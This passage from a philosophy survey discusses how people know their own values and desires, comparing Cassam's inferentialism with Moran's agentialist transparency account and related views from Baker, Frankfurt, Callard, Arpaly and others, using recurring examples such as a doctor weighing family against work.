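Another objection is that inferentialists treat people as passive observers of emotions they help to create. Charles Taylor's example is remorse, which is partly a sense that you did something wrong. If you think further and decide you did nothing wrong, the remorse may vanish, and if you come to understand better what was wrong, it may change in other ways.

Cassam accepts most of this and argues that a single thought can both help determine what someone feels and give them evidence of it. Suppose Ana isn't sure whether her low spirits in the car park are guilt or only sadness at missing her children. She asks herself whether she has wronged them by taking the shift. If she thinks she has, that thought helps to make her feeling guilt, and she can also infer from it that she feels guilt. If she decides on reflection that the children are happy with their grandmother,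 the feeling may change, and her new thought is evidence of that change.

This shows that inferentialists can allow people to shape their emotions. But Cassam's answer also concedes something to his opponents. When Ana asks whether she has wronged her children, she is asking about what she did and what it meant for them, not about her own mind. She gets her evidence by making up her mind about a moral question, much as Moran would have her do. She then infers what she feels from her conclusion. That inference may be wrong, since people sometimes still feel guilty after deciding they did nothing wrong.

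The last objection Cassam considers is that people can gain insight into themselves without inferring anything. He imagines reading *Anna Karenina* and seeing himself in Anna's husband, Karenin, who is unromantic and cold. In the example, Cassam has never thought of himself that way, and the discovery dismays him. He seems simply to see that he is like Karenin, without inferring it.

Cassam argues that the novel can't be the source of this knowledge, because it contains no information about him. It draws his attention to things he already half knew about himself and gives him a way to think about them. To notice that he resembles Karenin, he must already know something about how he behaves and feels. He then reasons that Karenin is cold, that he is like Karenin in the relevant ways, and that he is therefore cold too. If he notices only that he identifies with Karenin, he needs even more interpretation,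 because people can identify with characters they don't resemble.

Cassam is right that the reader brings the evidence to the novel. He is less convincing when he claims that seeing a resemblance must be an inference. A person can see that two sisters look alike without reasoning from the shape of their noses, and perhaps a reader can notice a likeness between two temperaments in the same way. Cassam's fallback is that inference would still be a basic source of substantial self-knowledge even if literature were another. This claim is enough for his argument and more plausible than the one he prefers.

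### Whether the distinction survives

Gertler's main criticism is that Cassam's distinction between trivial and substantial self-knowledge is hard to reconcile with his theory of how people acquire them. Gertler observes that all but one of the ten marks of substantial self-knowledge concern how people know something, and the exception is that the knowledge matters. But Cassam argues that nearly all self-knowledge has most or all of the other nine. For example, a man who is sure that he wants chocolate ice cream may realise when it arrives that he wanted vanilla, in which case he was mistaken and has corrected himself on new evidence.

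People can apparently be wrong even about their sensations. In a well-known example, a blindfolded student joining a fraternity expects a cigarette burn on his hands. When ice touches them instead, he mistakes the cold for a sharp pain. If knowledge of ice cream preferences and pains can be as fallible and indirect as knowledge of one's character, the nine marks do little to separate trivial from substantial self-knowledge.

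Cassam complained that there is "no excuse" for philosophers who try to explain only trivial self-knowledge. Gertler answers with a dilemma. If people get trivial and substantial self-knowledge in basically the same way, philosophers who study the trivial kind won't be badly misled about the substantial kind. If people get them in very different ways, a philosopher interested in knowledge that is unusually easy to get has good reason to concentrate on the trivial kind.

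Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion in a review of *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. He agrees with Cassam that self-knowledge rests on evidence, and argues that if all of it does, there is no principled distinction between the two kinds.

Cassam holds that substantial and trivial self-knowledge differ only in degree. Woody's knowledge that he is fastidious is obviously inferential, while a man's knowledge that he believes he is wearing socks is inferential but not obviously so. A difference in degree fits some of the marks of substantial self-knowledge, because some things take more effort to know than others, or there are more obstacles to knowing them. It doesn't fit marks such as resting on evidence, because on Cassam's theory nearly all self-knowledge rests on evidence, so Gertler is right that some marks should be dropped from the list.

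The most important obstacles remain on the list, however. Gertler accepts that a person's self-image is more likely to get in the way when she asks whether she is greedy or racist than when she asks which flavour she prefers. A man might be so attached to seeing himself as a chocolate lover that he can't admit he prefers vanilla, but then it would be reasonable to count this discovery as substantial.

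The mark of value also applies, but whether self-knowledge does any good depends on what the person wants to do with it. Cassam says that being unkind is morally worse if you believe that you are kind. Gertler suggests that this may be because you are then less likely to try to improve, but that would only explain it if you value kindness. A person who knows that he is unkind and is proud of it is at least as bad as one who wrongly believes that he is kind.

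Cassam largely agrees. In *The Value of Self-Knowledge*, a later draft chapter of the same book, he argues that people don't need to know their character or values to be true to them. He imagines Woody as a teenager, dropping popcorn on the cinema floor to fit in with his friends while cringing inwardly. Woody is being false to himself, but he only has to stop pretending to put this right, even if he never learns that he is fastidious. Similarly, Ana could put her family first for thirty years without ever believing that she does. Self-knowledge becomes useful to her when she has to choose and can't tell what she would regret, much as a coward benefits from recognising his cowardice before he joins the army.

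Gertler's argument does not affect Cassam's account of how people know their values. It is about which questions philosophers should study and how they should sort them, so Ana could accept all of it and keep looking for evidence about herself.

Carruthers makes another criticism that is more relevant to her. Cassam draws the evidence for substantial self-knowledge entirely from the individual's own past behaviour and promptings, but Carruthers thinks that many of the most important things people can learn about themselves come from general discoveries about human beings. For example, psychologists have found that people rely on their feelings when they make decisions, and that unrelated circumstances influence those feelings. To know how much she really wants something, a person would have to separate her response to the thing itself from the effects of the weather, the setting and her mood.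 Carruthers is not sure that anyone can do this.

This is an omission, but Cassam could fix it without giving up his theory. He already holds that people use background knowledge about what different feelings signify to interpret their evidence, and psychology could add to that knowledge. If Ana learns how strongly lack of sleep affects people's moods, she should give less weight to how she felt in the car park after five hours' sleep, and more to how she feels there when she is rested.

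### The believer and her biographer

Cassam argued that people can infer an attitude and still identify with it, so inferential self-knowledge need not be alienated. Boyle (2015), a follower of Moran, replies in *Critical Study* that needing to discover an attitude by inference involves a kind of alienation, even if the person then endorses the attitude.

Boyle's argument concerns belief. Suppose Ana considers whether the ward is short of staff and judges that it is. On Cassam's account, she can then infer that she believes it, because her beliefs usually agree with her judgments. Boyle objects that this divides her into a judge, who has settled the question about the ward, and a believer, who may or may not agree, so that she has to find out what she believes. He accepts that people are sometimes divided like this, when their conduct doesn't fit what they consciously judge, but he objects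 to Cassam building the division into even the most ordinary cases.

Boyle illustrates the oddity by imagining that the person speaks aloud. If Ana says "Yes, the ward is short of staff," she expresses her belief. If she adds "I believe the ward is short of staff," we would normally take her to be expressing the same belief again. But if Cassam is right, Boyle argues, her second remark expresses only a well-supported hypothesis about herself. To be accurate, she ought to say "The ward is short of staff, so it is extremely likely that I believe it is." Boyle says a report like that would make him want "to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer".

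In *Cassam on inferentialism*, a handout for a graduate course at MIT, Byrne and Paul (2015) question two details of this argument. They think "extremely likely" is a little unfair to Cassam, who holds that such an inference can give a person knowledge, not just a probable opinion. They also point out that Ana's inference should start from the premise that she *judges* the ward to be short of staff, not from the fact that it is.

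The second correction makes Cassam's position more accurate but exposes another problem, which Byrne and Paul also raise. Ana now has to know that she has made this judgment. If she knows it without inference, then some self-knowledge isn't inferential, and it is hard to see why she couldn't know her belief just as directly. If she infers it, she needs more evidence. Boyle's argument therefore succeeds for ordinary beliefs. When Ana has just made up her mind that the ward is short of staff, it is artificial to say that she must then discover whether she believes it.

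The argument should succeed for value judgments too, because they are beliefs. Once Ana has concluded that family life is worth more than a career, she doesn't need to look for signs that this is her opinion. But the argument doesn't carry over to valuing. Imagine the instinctive racist saying, "Race makes no moral difference, so it is extremely likely that I feel equal solidarity with everyone." It wouldn't be odd for him to treat these as separate matters, since he has settled what he thinks about race but still has to find out what he feels. His mistake would be to think that his opinion is strong evidence of his feelings.

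The division that Boyle finds strange in belief is common in values, because valuing includes feelings and habits of attention that may not follow a person's judgment. A rationalist could insist that people divided in this way, like Martin, haven't finished making up their minds. But those people would still need some way to find that out, and they can't do it by going over their reasons again.

Rationalists don't have to deny this. In *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits*, Schwenkler defends Moran's interest in trivial examples by comparing it to the philosophy of perception. Philosophers study how a person can see that a nearby object in good light is a teacup, even though many things that matter more are much harder to see. Schwenkler adds that knowing one's attitudes through conscious reasoning may be fundamental, in that other kinds of self-knowledge might be impossible without it.

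Woody's case makes this plausible. At the end of his investigation, he has to weigh his evidence and make up his mind that he is fastidious, and he can't keep checking whether he has done so. So in drawing his conclusion he relies on the kind of knowledge Boyle and Moran describe, though he couldn't have reached it without noticing how mess affects his mood.

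## Views that combine deciding and finding out

Woody had to make up his mind before his investigation could end. A person may also have to find out something about herself before she can make up her mind what to want. Several philosophers think people need both to decide and to find out, but they disagree about what there is to find, what remains to decide, and which comes first.

### Finding your desires before you deliberate

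Moran holds that a person ordinarily answers "Do I want X?" by making up her mind whether X is worth wanting. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, concludes that the person must be asking whether X is attractive to her. If she were asking whether X is good, the method would often fail, because someone can decide that it would be good to cycle to work and still want to drive. Moran himself accepted that an activity may appeal to a person because it is trivial and disgusting, and that he can still acknowledge the desire as his own.

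This is a problem for Moran's example of the man who wants to change jobs. To work out whether the new job attracts him, he has to think about its features and how much he wants them, so he needs to know some of his desires already. Deliberation may tell him whether he wants the job overall, but it can't be his most basic way of knowing what he wants.

Besides deliberation, the only way Moran describes of knowing what one values is to observe one's own speech and behaviour, and Webber thinks this evidence is too ambiguous to rely on. In Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, for example, Daniel wants to prove that he isn't as sentimental as other people think. Their main evidence is his fondness for his cats, so he decides to drown the cats in the Seine. At the water's edge he finds he can't. He had considered the evidence of his own behaviour, but had interpreted it in a way that hid how strongly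 he wanted to go on looking after the cats.

Webber takes an alternative from Sartre. People usually experience their desires in how things seem to them, and seldom as inner forces. To someone who wants to get to work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get up, and to someone thirsty, a glass of water looks inviting. In what Sartre calls "pure reflection", a person keeps attending to the object but now focuses on how it strikes her. The man with the job offer can ask whether his present commute seems arduous, and whether a day with his colleagues seems inviting. He finds out what attracts him, then uses that to decide about the job.

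Ashwell made a similar proposal about how desirable things look, and both proposals face the problem that a thing's appeal varies with sleep and mood. Webber's argument against observation is also limited, because it concerns only evidence that anyone could have. Katherine, the young mother in Lawlor's example, relies on her own memories and images, and Lawlor would have her interpret such things as how a newborn strikes her when she pictures one. It is also unclear whether pure reflection would have saved Daniel. Reflecting at home, he might have realized that he was fond of his cats, but he needed to know whether he cared more about them than about proving a point.

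### When neither desire is stronger

There may be no fact for Daniel to know. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, describes standing in a record shop with a CD in hand, wondering whether to buy it. Someone in that position obviously wants the CD to some extent, but may not know whether he wants it more than he wants to keep his fifteen dollars. Baker argues that such questions often have no answer until the person gives one.

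The strength of a desire seems to depend on both how strongly it moves someone to act and how intensely she feels it. A woman might be delighted to find her office clean but not bother to clean it, yet go out in the rain for another cup of coffee that would give her very little satisfaction. Baker has no clear intuition about which the woman wants more, and suspects that motivation and feeling can't be added together on a common scale.

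Each is also hard to measure on its own. An advertisement can make a person keener to buy something, but only while she is looking at the ad. Feelings differ in kind, so it is hard to know what it would mean for pride in finishing a marathon to be exactly as intense as the pleasure of a mediocre sitcom, even if the pride is clearly more intense. Baker expects this indeterminacy to be almost unavoidable when people ask what to do with their lives or whether they want children.

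A person's judgment about what they value can then settle part of the matter, much as a court's ruling can settle an unclear law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park but leaves it unclear whether skateboards count. A judge who rules that they do may mean only to report what the law already requires. But police, lawyers and other judges will act on the ruling, and for Hart the law consists of facts about what such people enforce and treat as authoritative. The ruling therefore helps to make itself correct. Baker calls such judgments "verdictive", adapting a term from the philosopher J. L. Austin.

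Suppose Ana's desires for time at home and for time on the ward are too close to rank, but she comes to believe that she wants time at home more. She will plan around that belief, and when the hospital calls, she will use her willpower to stay home. She becomes disposed to choose home in a wide range of situations, and that disposition is part of wanting one thing more than another. The change will feel to her like a discovery, because she based her belief on what she took to be evidence.

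Baker accepts that such beliefs can be false. Ana may fail to act on her belief, or she may act on it and feel the same as before. She also cannot choose the answer when one desire is clearly stronger. She examines the evidence first, and her conclusion partly determines the answer only when the evidence leaves the matter open.

Baker wants this result partly because it would be strange if the question had no answer in the very cases that lead people to ask it. This is a weak reason, since people ask plenty of questions that turn out to have no answer. A more persuasive reason is that believing you want one thing more than another changes how you plan.

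But this creates a problem for anyone who accepts the theory. If Ana knows that her desires are too close to rank, she has no evidence for believing that either is stronger. Baker concedes that she would have to believe it irrationally or leave the matter unresolved. Deciding to put her family first seems a better option, since she can do that without evidence that this desire is already stronger. Baker prefers beliefs to decisions because people usually experience their desires as things that happen to them. That is true of falling in love, but less obviously true of working out how to divide one's week.

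### Wanting as looking forward

Marcus considers desires for which the test of a good choice is whether the person enjoys it, such as wanting a dish on a menu or a particular career or partner. Three versions of a story about a woman named Issa illustrate a puzzle about knowledge that these desires raise.

In one version, Issa is hungry and asks her roommate, Rudy, what she wants. Rudy says ice cream, because Issa is always happy when she asks this and then eats ice cream, and always regrets eating anything else. Issa may now know that she wants ice cream, but she goes to the freezer on Rudy's advice, and the thought of ice cream doesn't attract her. In a second version, she feels listless and tries ice cream because it has helped before. In a third, she wakes in the night craving it. Marcus argues that only the third Issa knows her desire in a way that lets her act from it. Wanting ice cream,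 in this sense, is taking pleasure in the thought of eating it, so she doesn't have to infer the desire.

Someone who concludes that she wants ice cream can still be wrong, because it may not please her as she expects. Marcus imagines a person who has a longed-for affair with a film star, is miserable, and says, "I thought I wanted it, but I really didn't." Marcus takes this to be literally true. The person may have imagined the affair accurately and misjudged only how she would respond to it. If she were mistaken about her own beliefs, we would suspect that she was repressing something, but mistakes about what will please us are ordinary. On this account, a person first gauges how a prospect strikes her, then decides whether to pursue it, and learns only later whether it was what she wanted.

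Interpreting one's promptings has a limited role here. Marcus compares it to a ladder. It can bring Katherine to look forward to another child, and after that she no longer needs it. Lawlor also treats such anticipation as a sign of success.

The claim that a disappointed person never had the desire is harder to accept. Someone who saves for ten years to see Venice and then finds it hot and crowded surely did want to see it. Marcus accepts this only in a sense of "want" that he considers secondary.

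Enjoyment is also a poor test of much that people value. Marcus sets aside desires that rest purely on a judgment about what to do, such as wanting to divide the breakfast bacon equally between one's children because that is fair. Ana's concern for her family includes desires of this kind and others that don't rest purely on such a judgment. She may want to sit up all night with a feverish child, and even if she hated every minute of it, she would not have been wrong in thinking she wanted to.

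### The dancer

Marcus complains that Lawlor makes Katherine a spectator of her own mind. The philosopher Josep Corbí objects more broadly that Moran's side and Cassam's both assume that anyone who relies on evidence about herself must look at it as a detached outsider would.

Corbí's counterexample is a graceful dancer. Unlike an unimaginative dancer, who moves according to rules, she listens to the music, notices the emotions and bodily sensations it stirs in her, and lets them guide her movements. These responses help her grasp the order in the music, though she may misread them. They also change as she attends to them, so she isn't watching them from outside. A sympathetic friend might notice the same responses but couldn't shape them in this way.

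Corbí calls the dancer's attitude "receptive passivity". He compares it to understanding a proof, where a person can't help accepting the conclusion but doesn't feel overpowered. For the dancer, finding out how the music moves her and deciding how to respond are a single process. Katherine might attend to her memories of a newborn in the same way, without treating them as symptoms of a desire that is already fixed.

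This seems true to how people often come to understand their feelings. But Corbí also treats successfully changing oneself as a sign of having understood oneself correctly, which is too generous. A recruit to a cult may attend closely to how the singing moves him, let himself go, and end up both transformed and deceived. Corbí admits that a person's faults can distort this kind of attention, so people will sometimes also need the more detached kind of evidence, including what their friends have noticed.

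### What you cannot bring yourself to do

Frankfurt thinks that people can discover what they care about by finding that they can't do something, as Daniel learned how much his cats mattered to him when he couldn't go through with drowning them. A person may judge an action appropriate, or even required, and be capable of it, but find when the time comes that he can't bring himself to do it. Frankfurt calls such an action "unthinkable" for him, and the limit on his will a "volitional necessity". For example, a mother may find that she can't abandon her child, even though she feels tempted to. These limits lie within the person, but since she can't remove them at will, she can be right or wrong about them.

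People still have to decide how to treat the desires they find. Frankfurt imagines a father who suddenly has a desire to kill the son he loves and rejects it with horror. Frankfurt holds that the rejected desire gives the father no reason to act, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. So a person first finds desires in himself and then either accepts them as his own or refuses to let them count, but he has no such choice about what he loves.

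An inability to act can have other causes, however. A man who can't bring himself to jump off a high diving board is probably just afraid. Frankfurt's 1982 paper on caring deals with such cases by requiring that the person also be unwilling to lose the inability. The man would be glad to lose his, but the mother would not. This is a good answer, but it means that finding she can't do something isn't enough to show someone what she cares about. She also has to know whether she is unwilling to lose the inability, and she may have to think about her reasons to know that.

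Ana could learn something about her values from what she can't bring herself to do. If the hospital offered her two years abroad without her family, she might find that she couldn't sign the contract. She might also find that she couldn't give up medicine. But she can bring herself either to take a Saturday shift or to refuse it, so she can't learn from these limits how to rank family and medicine in an ordinary week.

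Frankfurt argued that our decisions would be arbitrary unless there were some things we couldn't help caring about. Some critics think people are freer than this. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues that people can form their cares autonomously without first discovering what they can't help caring about. Helm also defends a freedom to change what one cares about, in which emotions play a central part.

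### Deciding first and finding out later

In some cases people decide first and then find out what they want. Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, argues that to want something is to need it and lack it. On this view, a woman who is short of protein wants protein, whether or not she knows it. But what people need depends partly on their roles, some of which they choose. When Ana became a doctor and a parent, she acquired needs that she then had to find out about, because it is hard to know what being good at either role involves.

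People can bring about only so much in this way. Hunter suggests that someone who decides to be an assassin may not really need a compact weapon, because she ought not to be an assassin. On this theory, an undetected vitamin deficiency counts as a want, which is not the kind of thing Ana is trying to discover. But the theory shows how a choice can give a person something new to find out about herself.

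The American philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people can work to acquire new values. In "Aspiration", an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, a podcast with the economist Robin Hanson, she defines aspiration as rationally coming to value something new for its own sake. Someone who tries to enjoy exercise because he wants to be healthy isn't aspiring, since he already values health. But someone who suspects that classical music has more in it than he can yet hear may listen repeatedly, trying to notice what is good about it. Callard calls this "trying to like it", and thinks it takes more than being open to the music and hoping for the best.

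Hanson objected that such a person may only be discovering what he would have liked all along. A man who believes he hates mushrooms may enjoy a mushroom sauce, and would have enjoyed it 12 years earlier if he had tried it. Callard replied that a student always had the potential to learn geometry but still had to learn it, and that checking what geometry she already knows is different from learning more. Similarly, a person can look inward to find the values she already has, but she will probably have to go to Paris to come to value it.

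The difference between discovering a value and acquiring one matters for self-knowledge, though Hanson doubted that much else depended on it. Suppose Martin spends a year of Saturdays at his children's football matches and comes to love them. On Hanson's view, he may have discovered a value he had from the start, while on Callard's he acquired it that year. Callard's description fits him better, because when he began he had only the capacity to develop the feelings and interest that valuing something usually involves.

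Martin's plan also looks more rational on Callard's account than on Moran's, where Martin is working on himself from outside. He decides to pay attention to his children, and by paying attention, he finds out what is good about being with them. He has no new value to know about until then. But in Minds Almost Meeting, Callard warns that people can be so determined to see the value in a partner or a field of study that they keep putting more into it without making progress. She suggests that people who have acquired a value can usually explain what is good about the thing they value. That is only a rough test, since Martin could probably have given a reasonable explanation of what is good about family life before he cared about it.

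### Whether this helps Katherine and Ana

Katherine nearly mistook her wish to have her son "all over again" for a wish for a second child. Moran's model doesn't explain this well, because Katherine hadn't changed her mind about any reason for having a child. Lawlor's account explains it well. Marcus can add that the mistake would have mattered because a second child would have been somebody new, so Katherine would never have had the pleasure she was looking forward to.

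Baker's theory is more useful if a person's promptings never settle into a pattern. Suppose she ends up saying, "I wanted it, but not enough." If her desire had a definite strength that she could discover, this statement is either a correct report or a convenient story. On Baker's theory, the statement can start out with too little evidence to support it and become true as she lives by it.

A sceptic could reply that this only redescribes the conflict, since any lasting answer could count as either found or made, and Katherine would feel no difference. But her earlier promptings could be evidence either way. They could show that she had discovered an old desire, but if they were mixed, and her feelings and conduct became consistent only after she answered, her answer probably helped make them consistent. An inferentialist who assumes that she had the desire all along can't easily explain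 that change. Moran can explain it as a result of her commitment, but he gives no reason why the commitment should hold better when her desires were evenly matched.

Ana can separate her problem into three questions. She can find out whether she cares about her family and about medicine from how they strike her and from what she couldn't give up. Which of them came first over the past ten years is a historical fact that no decision can change. But there may not yet be an answer to which comes first now. If she relied on deliberation alone, she would trust her Sunday conclusion too much, but if she relied only on evidence, she might spend years examining her moods in the car park for a ranking that doesn't exist.

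The combined views are less helpful for understanding Martin in the middle of his year of Saturdays. Frankfurt can agree with Callard that people sometimes come to love things after long effort, since he denies only that they can do it by an act of will. But neither explains when Martin may truthfully say that he values time with his children. A follower of Moran might let him say it once he is committed to them, while a follower of Cassam would have him wait until he has the feelings, so the original disagreement remains on this point.

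Ana would do best to look at the evidence first. If years of it clearly suggest that she values her work more, a decision to put her family first may not last. If the evidence is still mixed after an honest look, more of the same is unlikely to help, and she may as well make that decision, turn down the Saturday shifts, and see whether she sticks to it the next time the ward calls.

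## Attitudes that do not follow one's judgment

Suppose Ana decides to put her family first and turns down every Saturday shift for a year. She still thinks she was right, but she spends her Saturdays thinking about the ward, and a colleague's message about a patient interests her more than anything her children tell her. A follower of Moran might say that her considered judgment expresses what she values, and that her preoccupation with the ward is a problem she has yet to deal with. A follower of Cassam might say that a year was a fair test, and that she has learned she values her work more. The two views disagree most clearly about people whose feelings stay the same whatever they conclude.

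### Recalcitrant, alienated and missing attitudes

Attitudes can fail to follow judgment in several ways. A recalcitrant attitude persists even though the person judges that there is no good reason for it. *Substantial Self-Knowledge and the Necessity of Avowal* (Kloosterboer, 2022) quotes the philosopher Casey Doyle's description of being afraid on planes. Doyle knows that flying is far safer than many everyday activities and would rather not be afraid, but often feels fear at take-off.

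An alienated attitude is one that a person knows she has, usually only from evidence, but can't endorse or speak for as her own. If someone infers from her own coldness that she resents her brother, her resentment is alienated, but it goes against her judgment only if she thinks he doesn't deserve it. Doyle's fear of flying is recalcitrant without being alienated. Doyle calls the situation a mess, but one seen from the inside, because on the plane the idea that flying is dangerous seems compelling. Kloosterboer adds that the fear must involve some view of the world, since otherwise it couldn't conflict with the belief that flying is safe.

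People can also lack an attitude that their judgment supports. Martin judges time with his children to be valuable but feels little for it. Moran gives milder examples, in which he accepts that a stick of gum or a trip to Geneva is worth wanting but has no desire for either. Unlike someone who doesn't want gum, Martin minds his lack of feeling, because he thinks he ought to care about his own children.

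These conditions mislead people who use the transparency method, but in opposite ways. Doyle, if asked "Is there anything to fear?", would say no and overlook a fear, whereas Martin would credit himself with a concern he doesn't have. Martin's mistake is probably harder to notice, because people feel their fears but don't usually feel the lack of a feeling. He might never have thought about it if his wife hadn't told him how hurt the children were.

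### The patient in analysis

Moran's main example of an alienated attitude is a patient in psychoanalysis. She feels that a boy betrayed her when they were children, but she can't discover that she feels this way by thinking about him. She and her analyst have to work it out from evidence, such as her dreams and how she reacts when friends let her down. She becomes thoroughly convinced that she feels betrayed. Yet when she considers what the boy actually did, she concludes that he didn't betray her, or that she can't settle whether he did.

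The transparency method fails here because her judgment about what the boy did doesn't determine how she feels about him. If she answered "Do I feel betrayed?" by asking "Did he betray me?", she would say no, and she would be wrong about herself.

Moran thinks the patient does feel betrayed, even though she won't say that the boy betrayed her. What she says is only one piece of evidence about her feelings, and the rest suggests that she feels betrayed. The philosopher Georges Rey suggested instead that the attitudes people avow and the attitudes that explain their behaviour are of different kinds, much as "jade" names two different minerals. The patient would then have an avowed belief that the boy was innocent and an explanatory belief that he was guilty. Moran objects that if the two beliefs were merely different in kind, there would be nothing wrong with having both, whereas the patient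 is in conflict because she takes incompatible views of the same boy.

Moran thinks she has lost the connection between what she feels and what she thinks of the boy, even though she is right about her feelings. Suppose she found an old letter proving that he had kept her secret after all. She could agree that he was innocent and add that this has no bearing on whether she feels betrayed. *Inhibited Intentionality* quotes Moran, who calls a belief that a person can't avow "cognitively isolated" because the person can't review and revise it in the normal way.

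Gathering more evidence about herself would only make her surer that she has the feeling. Psychoanalysts distinguish accepting an interpretation only intellectually, which they often regard as a form of resistance, from "working through" it until it changes how the patient thinks and feels. Moran believes that analysis should end with the patient able to avow her attitude. She might remember that the boy told everyone a secret she had trusted him with, and sincerely say "He betrayed me." Her feeling would then depend on what she thinks he did, so it might soften if she learned that an adult had forced the secret out of him. Or she might conclude that he had done nothing wrong and stop feeling betrayed. Either way, she could again find out how she feels by thinking about him. Moran doubts there is a helpful general account of how people reach this point.

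An inferentialist can reply that the patient needed the evidence first. Before her analysis she would have sincerely denied feeling betrayed, and she couldn't ask whether the feeling was justified until she knew she had it. Moran accepts that people sometimes have to learn about themselves from evidence. Halfway through her analysis, the patient seems to know how she feels, but she can't yet change the feeling by thinking about the boy.

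### A phobia

A woman with a phobia of spiders also can't change how she feels by thinking about what she fears. She knows that the spider in the bath is harmless, but she is still terrified of it. She doesn't need an analyst to tell her that she is afraid, because she feels the fear at once. The patient has the further difficulty that she can't tell what she feels without evidence.

The two women also want different things from treatment. The patient may discover that she was right to feel betrayed. The woman with the phobia wants to be rid of her fear, not to discover that it was justified, and she may do so by gradually getting used to spiders, without ever being able to avow the fear. Moran uses phobias as an example of how people can take responsibility for an attitude from the outside.

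Her fear of the spider is poor evidence of what she values. It doesn't belong to the kind of emotional pattern Helm describes, since she doesn't think the spider threatens anything she cherishes. So a feeling is not a sign of someone's values merely because it resists their judgment.

### Which attitude shows what the person values

Some philosophers think that when judgment and feeling conflict, we should look to the attitude the person endorses. Kloosterboer defends this view using an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel, whose situation resembles Ana's, says that he values family over work. But he leaves for work early and comes home late, and his mind wanders to philosophy on family vacations. His rising prestige elates him more than his son's successes at school. He concludes that people tend to have poor knowledge of the values that matter most to them.

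Kloosterboer replies that someone whose conduct doesn't match his words may know what he values and be failing to live up to it. Nobody can fail to live up to a value they don't have, so if such failures are possible, the mismatch doesn't prove that he is ignorant of his values. An observer also can't always tell what the mismatch means. If a woman gets up to make green tea but makes lapsang souchong, you have to ask her whether she made a mistake or changed her mind.

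Kloosterboer limits this by holding that a man who neglected his family, never regretted it and shrugged off all criticism wouldn't count as valuing them, whatever he said. This limit is sensible, but it makes the man's feelings matter a great deal in the disputed cases. If Schwitzgebel is stung when his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, he is probably falling short of a value he holds. If he calmly agrees that she has a point, he is more like Martin. Kloosterboer suggests that Schwitzgebel and his wife would have to negotiate how much engagement his care for his family demands. They would have to negotiate how many evenings he should spend at home, but they can't negotiate how pleased he was by his son's exam results.

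People also have a practical reason to side with the attitude they endorse. Moran describes someone who is sure she will give in to temptation sooner or later, and so decides to do it now, in a controlled way. Each time she does this, she gains evidence that she will do it again, until her predictions about herself look far more reliable than her decisions. If Ana takes every restless Saturday as proof that she is a doctor first and a mother second, she may gradually make it true. She therefore has reason to be careful about how she uses the evidence, though this doesn't show that the evidence is misleading.

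The first argument for the resistant attitude is that it has survived opposition. Ana could have adopted her principle that family comes first to fit her picture of herself, but she can't have adopted her interest in the ward for that reason, since it conflicts with that picture. People absorb many of their principles from those around them, and their feelings are sometimes better than those principles.

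The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses a famous example of this in a 2003 book. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a white boy who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Everyone Huck knows has taught him that helping a slave to escape is stealing, and he believes it. He feels so guilty about wronging Jim's owner, Miss Watson, that he sets off in a canoe to report him. As he paddles away, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Then Huck meets two armed men hunting for runaway slaves and finds he can't turn Jim in. He tells them that the man on his raft is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right.

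If Huck used the transparency method, he would ask whether he ought to protect Jim's freedom, answer that he ought not to, and conclude that he doesn't value it. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit for protecting Jim, which he wouldn't if he had only been squeamish or lost his nerve. Through living and talking with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person like himself, though he never states this as a principle. Huck acts on a good reason to help Jim, even though he doesn't recognise it as one.

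Agentialists can accept much of this. Moran (2007) says in *Replies to Critics* that some kinds of reason are more articulate than others, and that a dancer following the music is using her reason because she is trying to get something right. Huck could be using his reason similarly when he responds to Jim. If so, the reasons a person can state may not be the ones he is responding to, and asking Huck for his reasons would be a bad way to find out what he values.

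It doesn't follow that the resistant attitude always shows what someone values. Readers side with Huck's feelings because they know slavery is wrong. The instinctive racist has good principles and bad feelings, and most people would be reluctant to say that only his feelings show what he values. We can't decide which attitude belongs to a person by deciding which one is better. Arpaly is also mainly concerned with whether Huck deserves credit, which is a different question from what he values, although he could hardly deserve credit for a concern that wasn't his.

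If valuing something is caring about it in a lasting way, we don't have to dismiss either of Huck's attitudes. He takes risks for Jim, and his feelings depend on what happens to Jim. He lacks only the judgment that Jim should be free, much as Rafael lacked only a good opinion of football, so it is reasonable to say that he values Jim's freedom. But his guilt about Miss Watson is also real, and he did set off in the canoe, so he probably also values doing what people have taught him is right. He learns which concern is stronger when he has to give one up. Later he imagines having turned Jim in and realises that he would have felt just as bad, which is the kind of evidence Lawlor thinks people use to learn what they want.

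Ana's feelings on her free Saturdays are more like Huck's concern for Jim than like a phobia, if she worries about particular patients and is glad when they recover. That concern is no less hers because she judges that her family should come first. But the year may also have shown her that she values her family, if she would now be sorry to miss a bedtime. In that case Cassam's follower would be oversimplifying to say that she has discovered her real priority, because the year has given her evidence of two values and she has acted on one of them throughout.

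### Objections to Moran's treatment

Moran's account of the patient could suggest that a person recovers from an alienated attitude by becoming able to avow it. Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, objected with the case of a patient he called Mr. A, who finds betrayal everywhere. Mr. A could easily avow that someone betrayed him early in life. As Moran explains in his reply, Mr. A would do what the transparency method requires by looking at the world and finding reasons to feel betrayed, and life is ambiguous enough that he would always find some. Avowing the attitude, rather than only attributing it to himself, would be part of his defence against getting better.

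Moran accepts this and says there are "pathologies of avowal". He holds that a talking cure depends on the capacity to avow attitudes, but that avowing an attitude isn't enough to make a person healthy or free, or to make the attitude true to the facts. He also rejects what he calls the Hollywood version of analysis, in which a man remembers his childhood trauma and his neurosis vanishes.

This is a large concession for anyone who hoped to identify a person's values by what she endorses. Ana could deal with her restlessness by building a case for the ward until she sincerely avowed that her patients' needs come before her family's. Her judgment and feelings would then agree, but if she had built the case only to stop feeling guilty, their agreement would be poor evidence that she had thought well about her life.

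Bernard Reginster's objection concerned responsibility. Moran had discussed a character in a Kingsley Amis novel, a self-described "rakehell", who comes home wiping another woman's lipstick from his mouth. He feels ashamed, then thinks his shame shows he is rather a good chap, and dislikes himself even more for thinking so. Reginster took Moran to be saying that the man evades responsibility simply by viewing his shame as an observer would. He found this implausible, since people can observe their own attitudes and still take responsibility for them.

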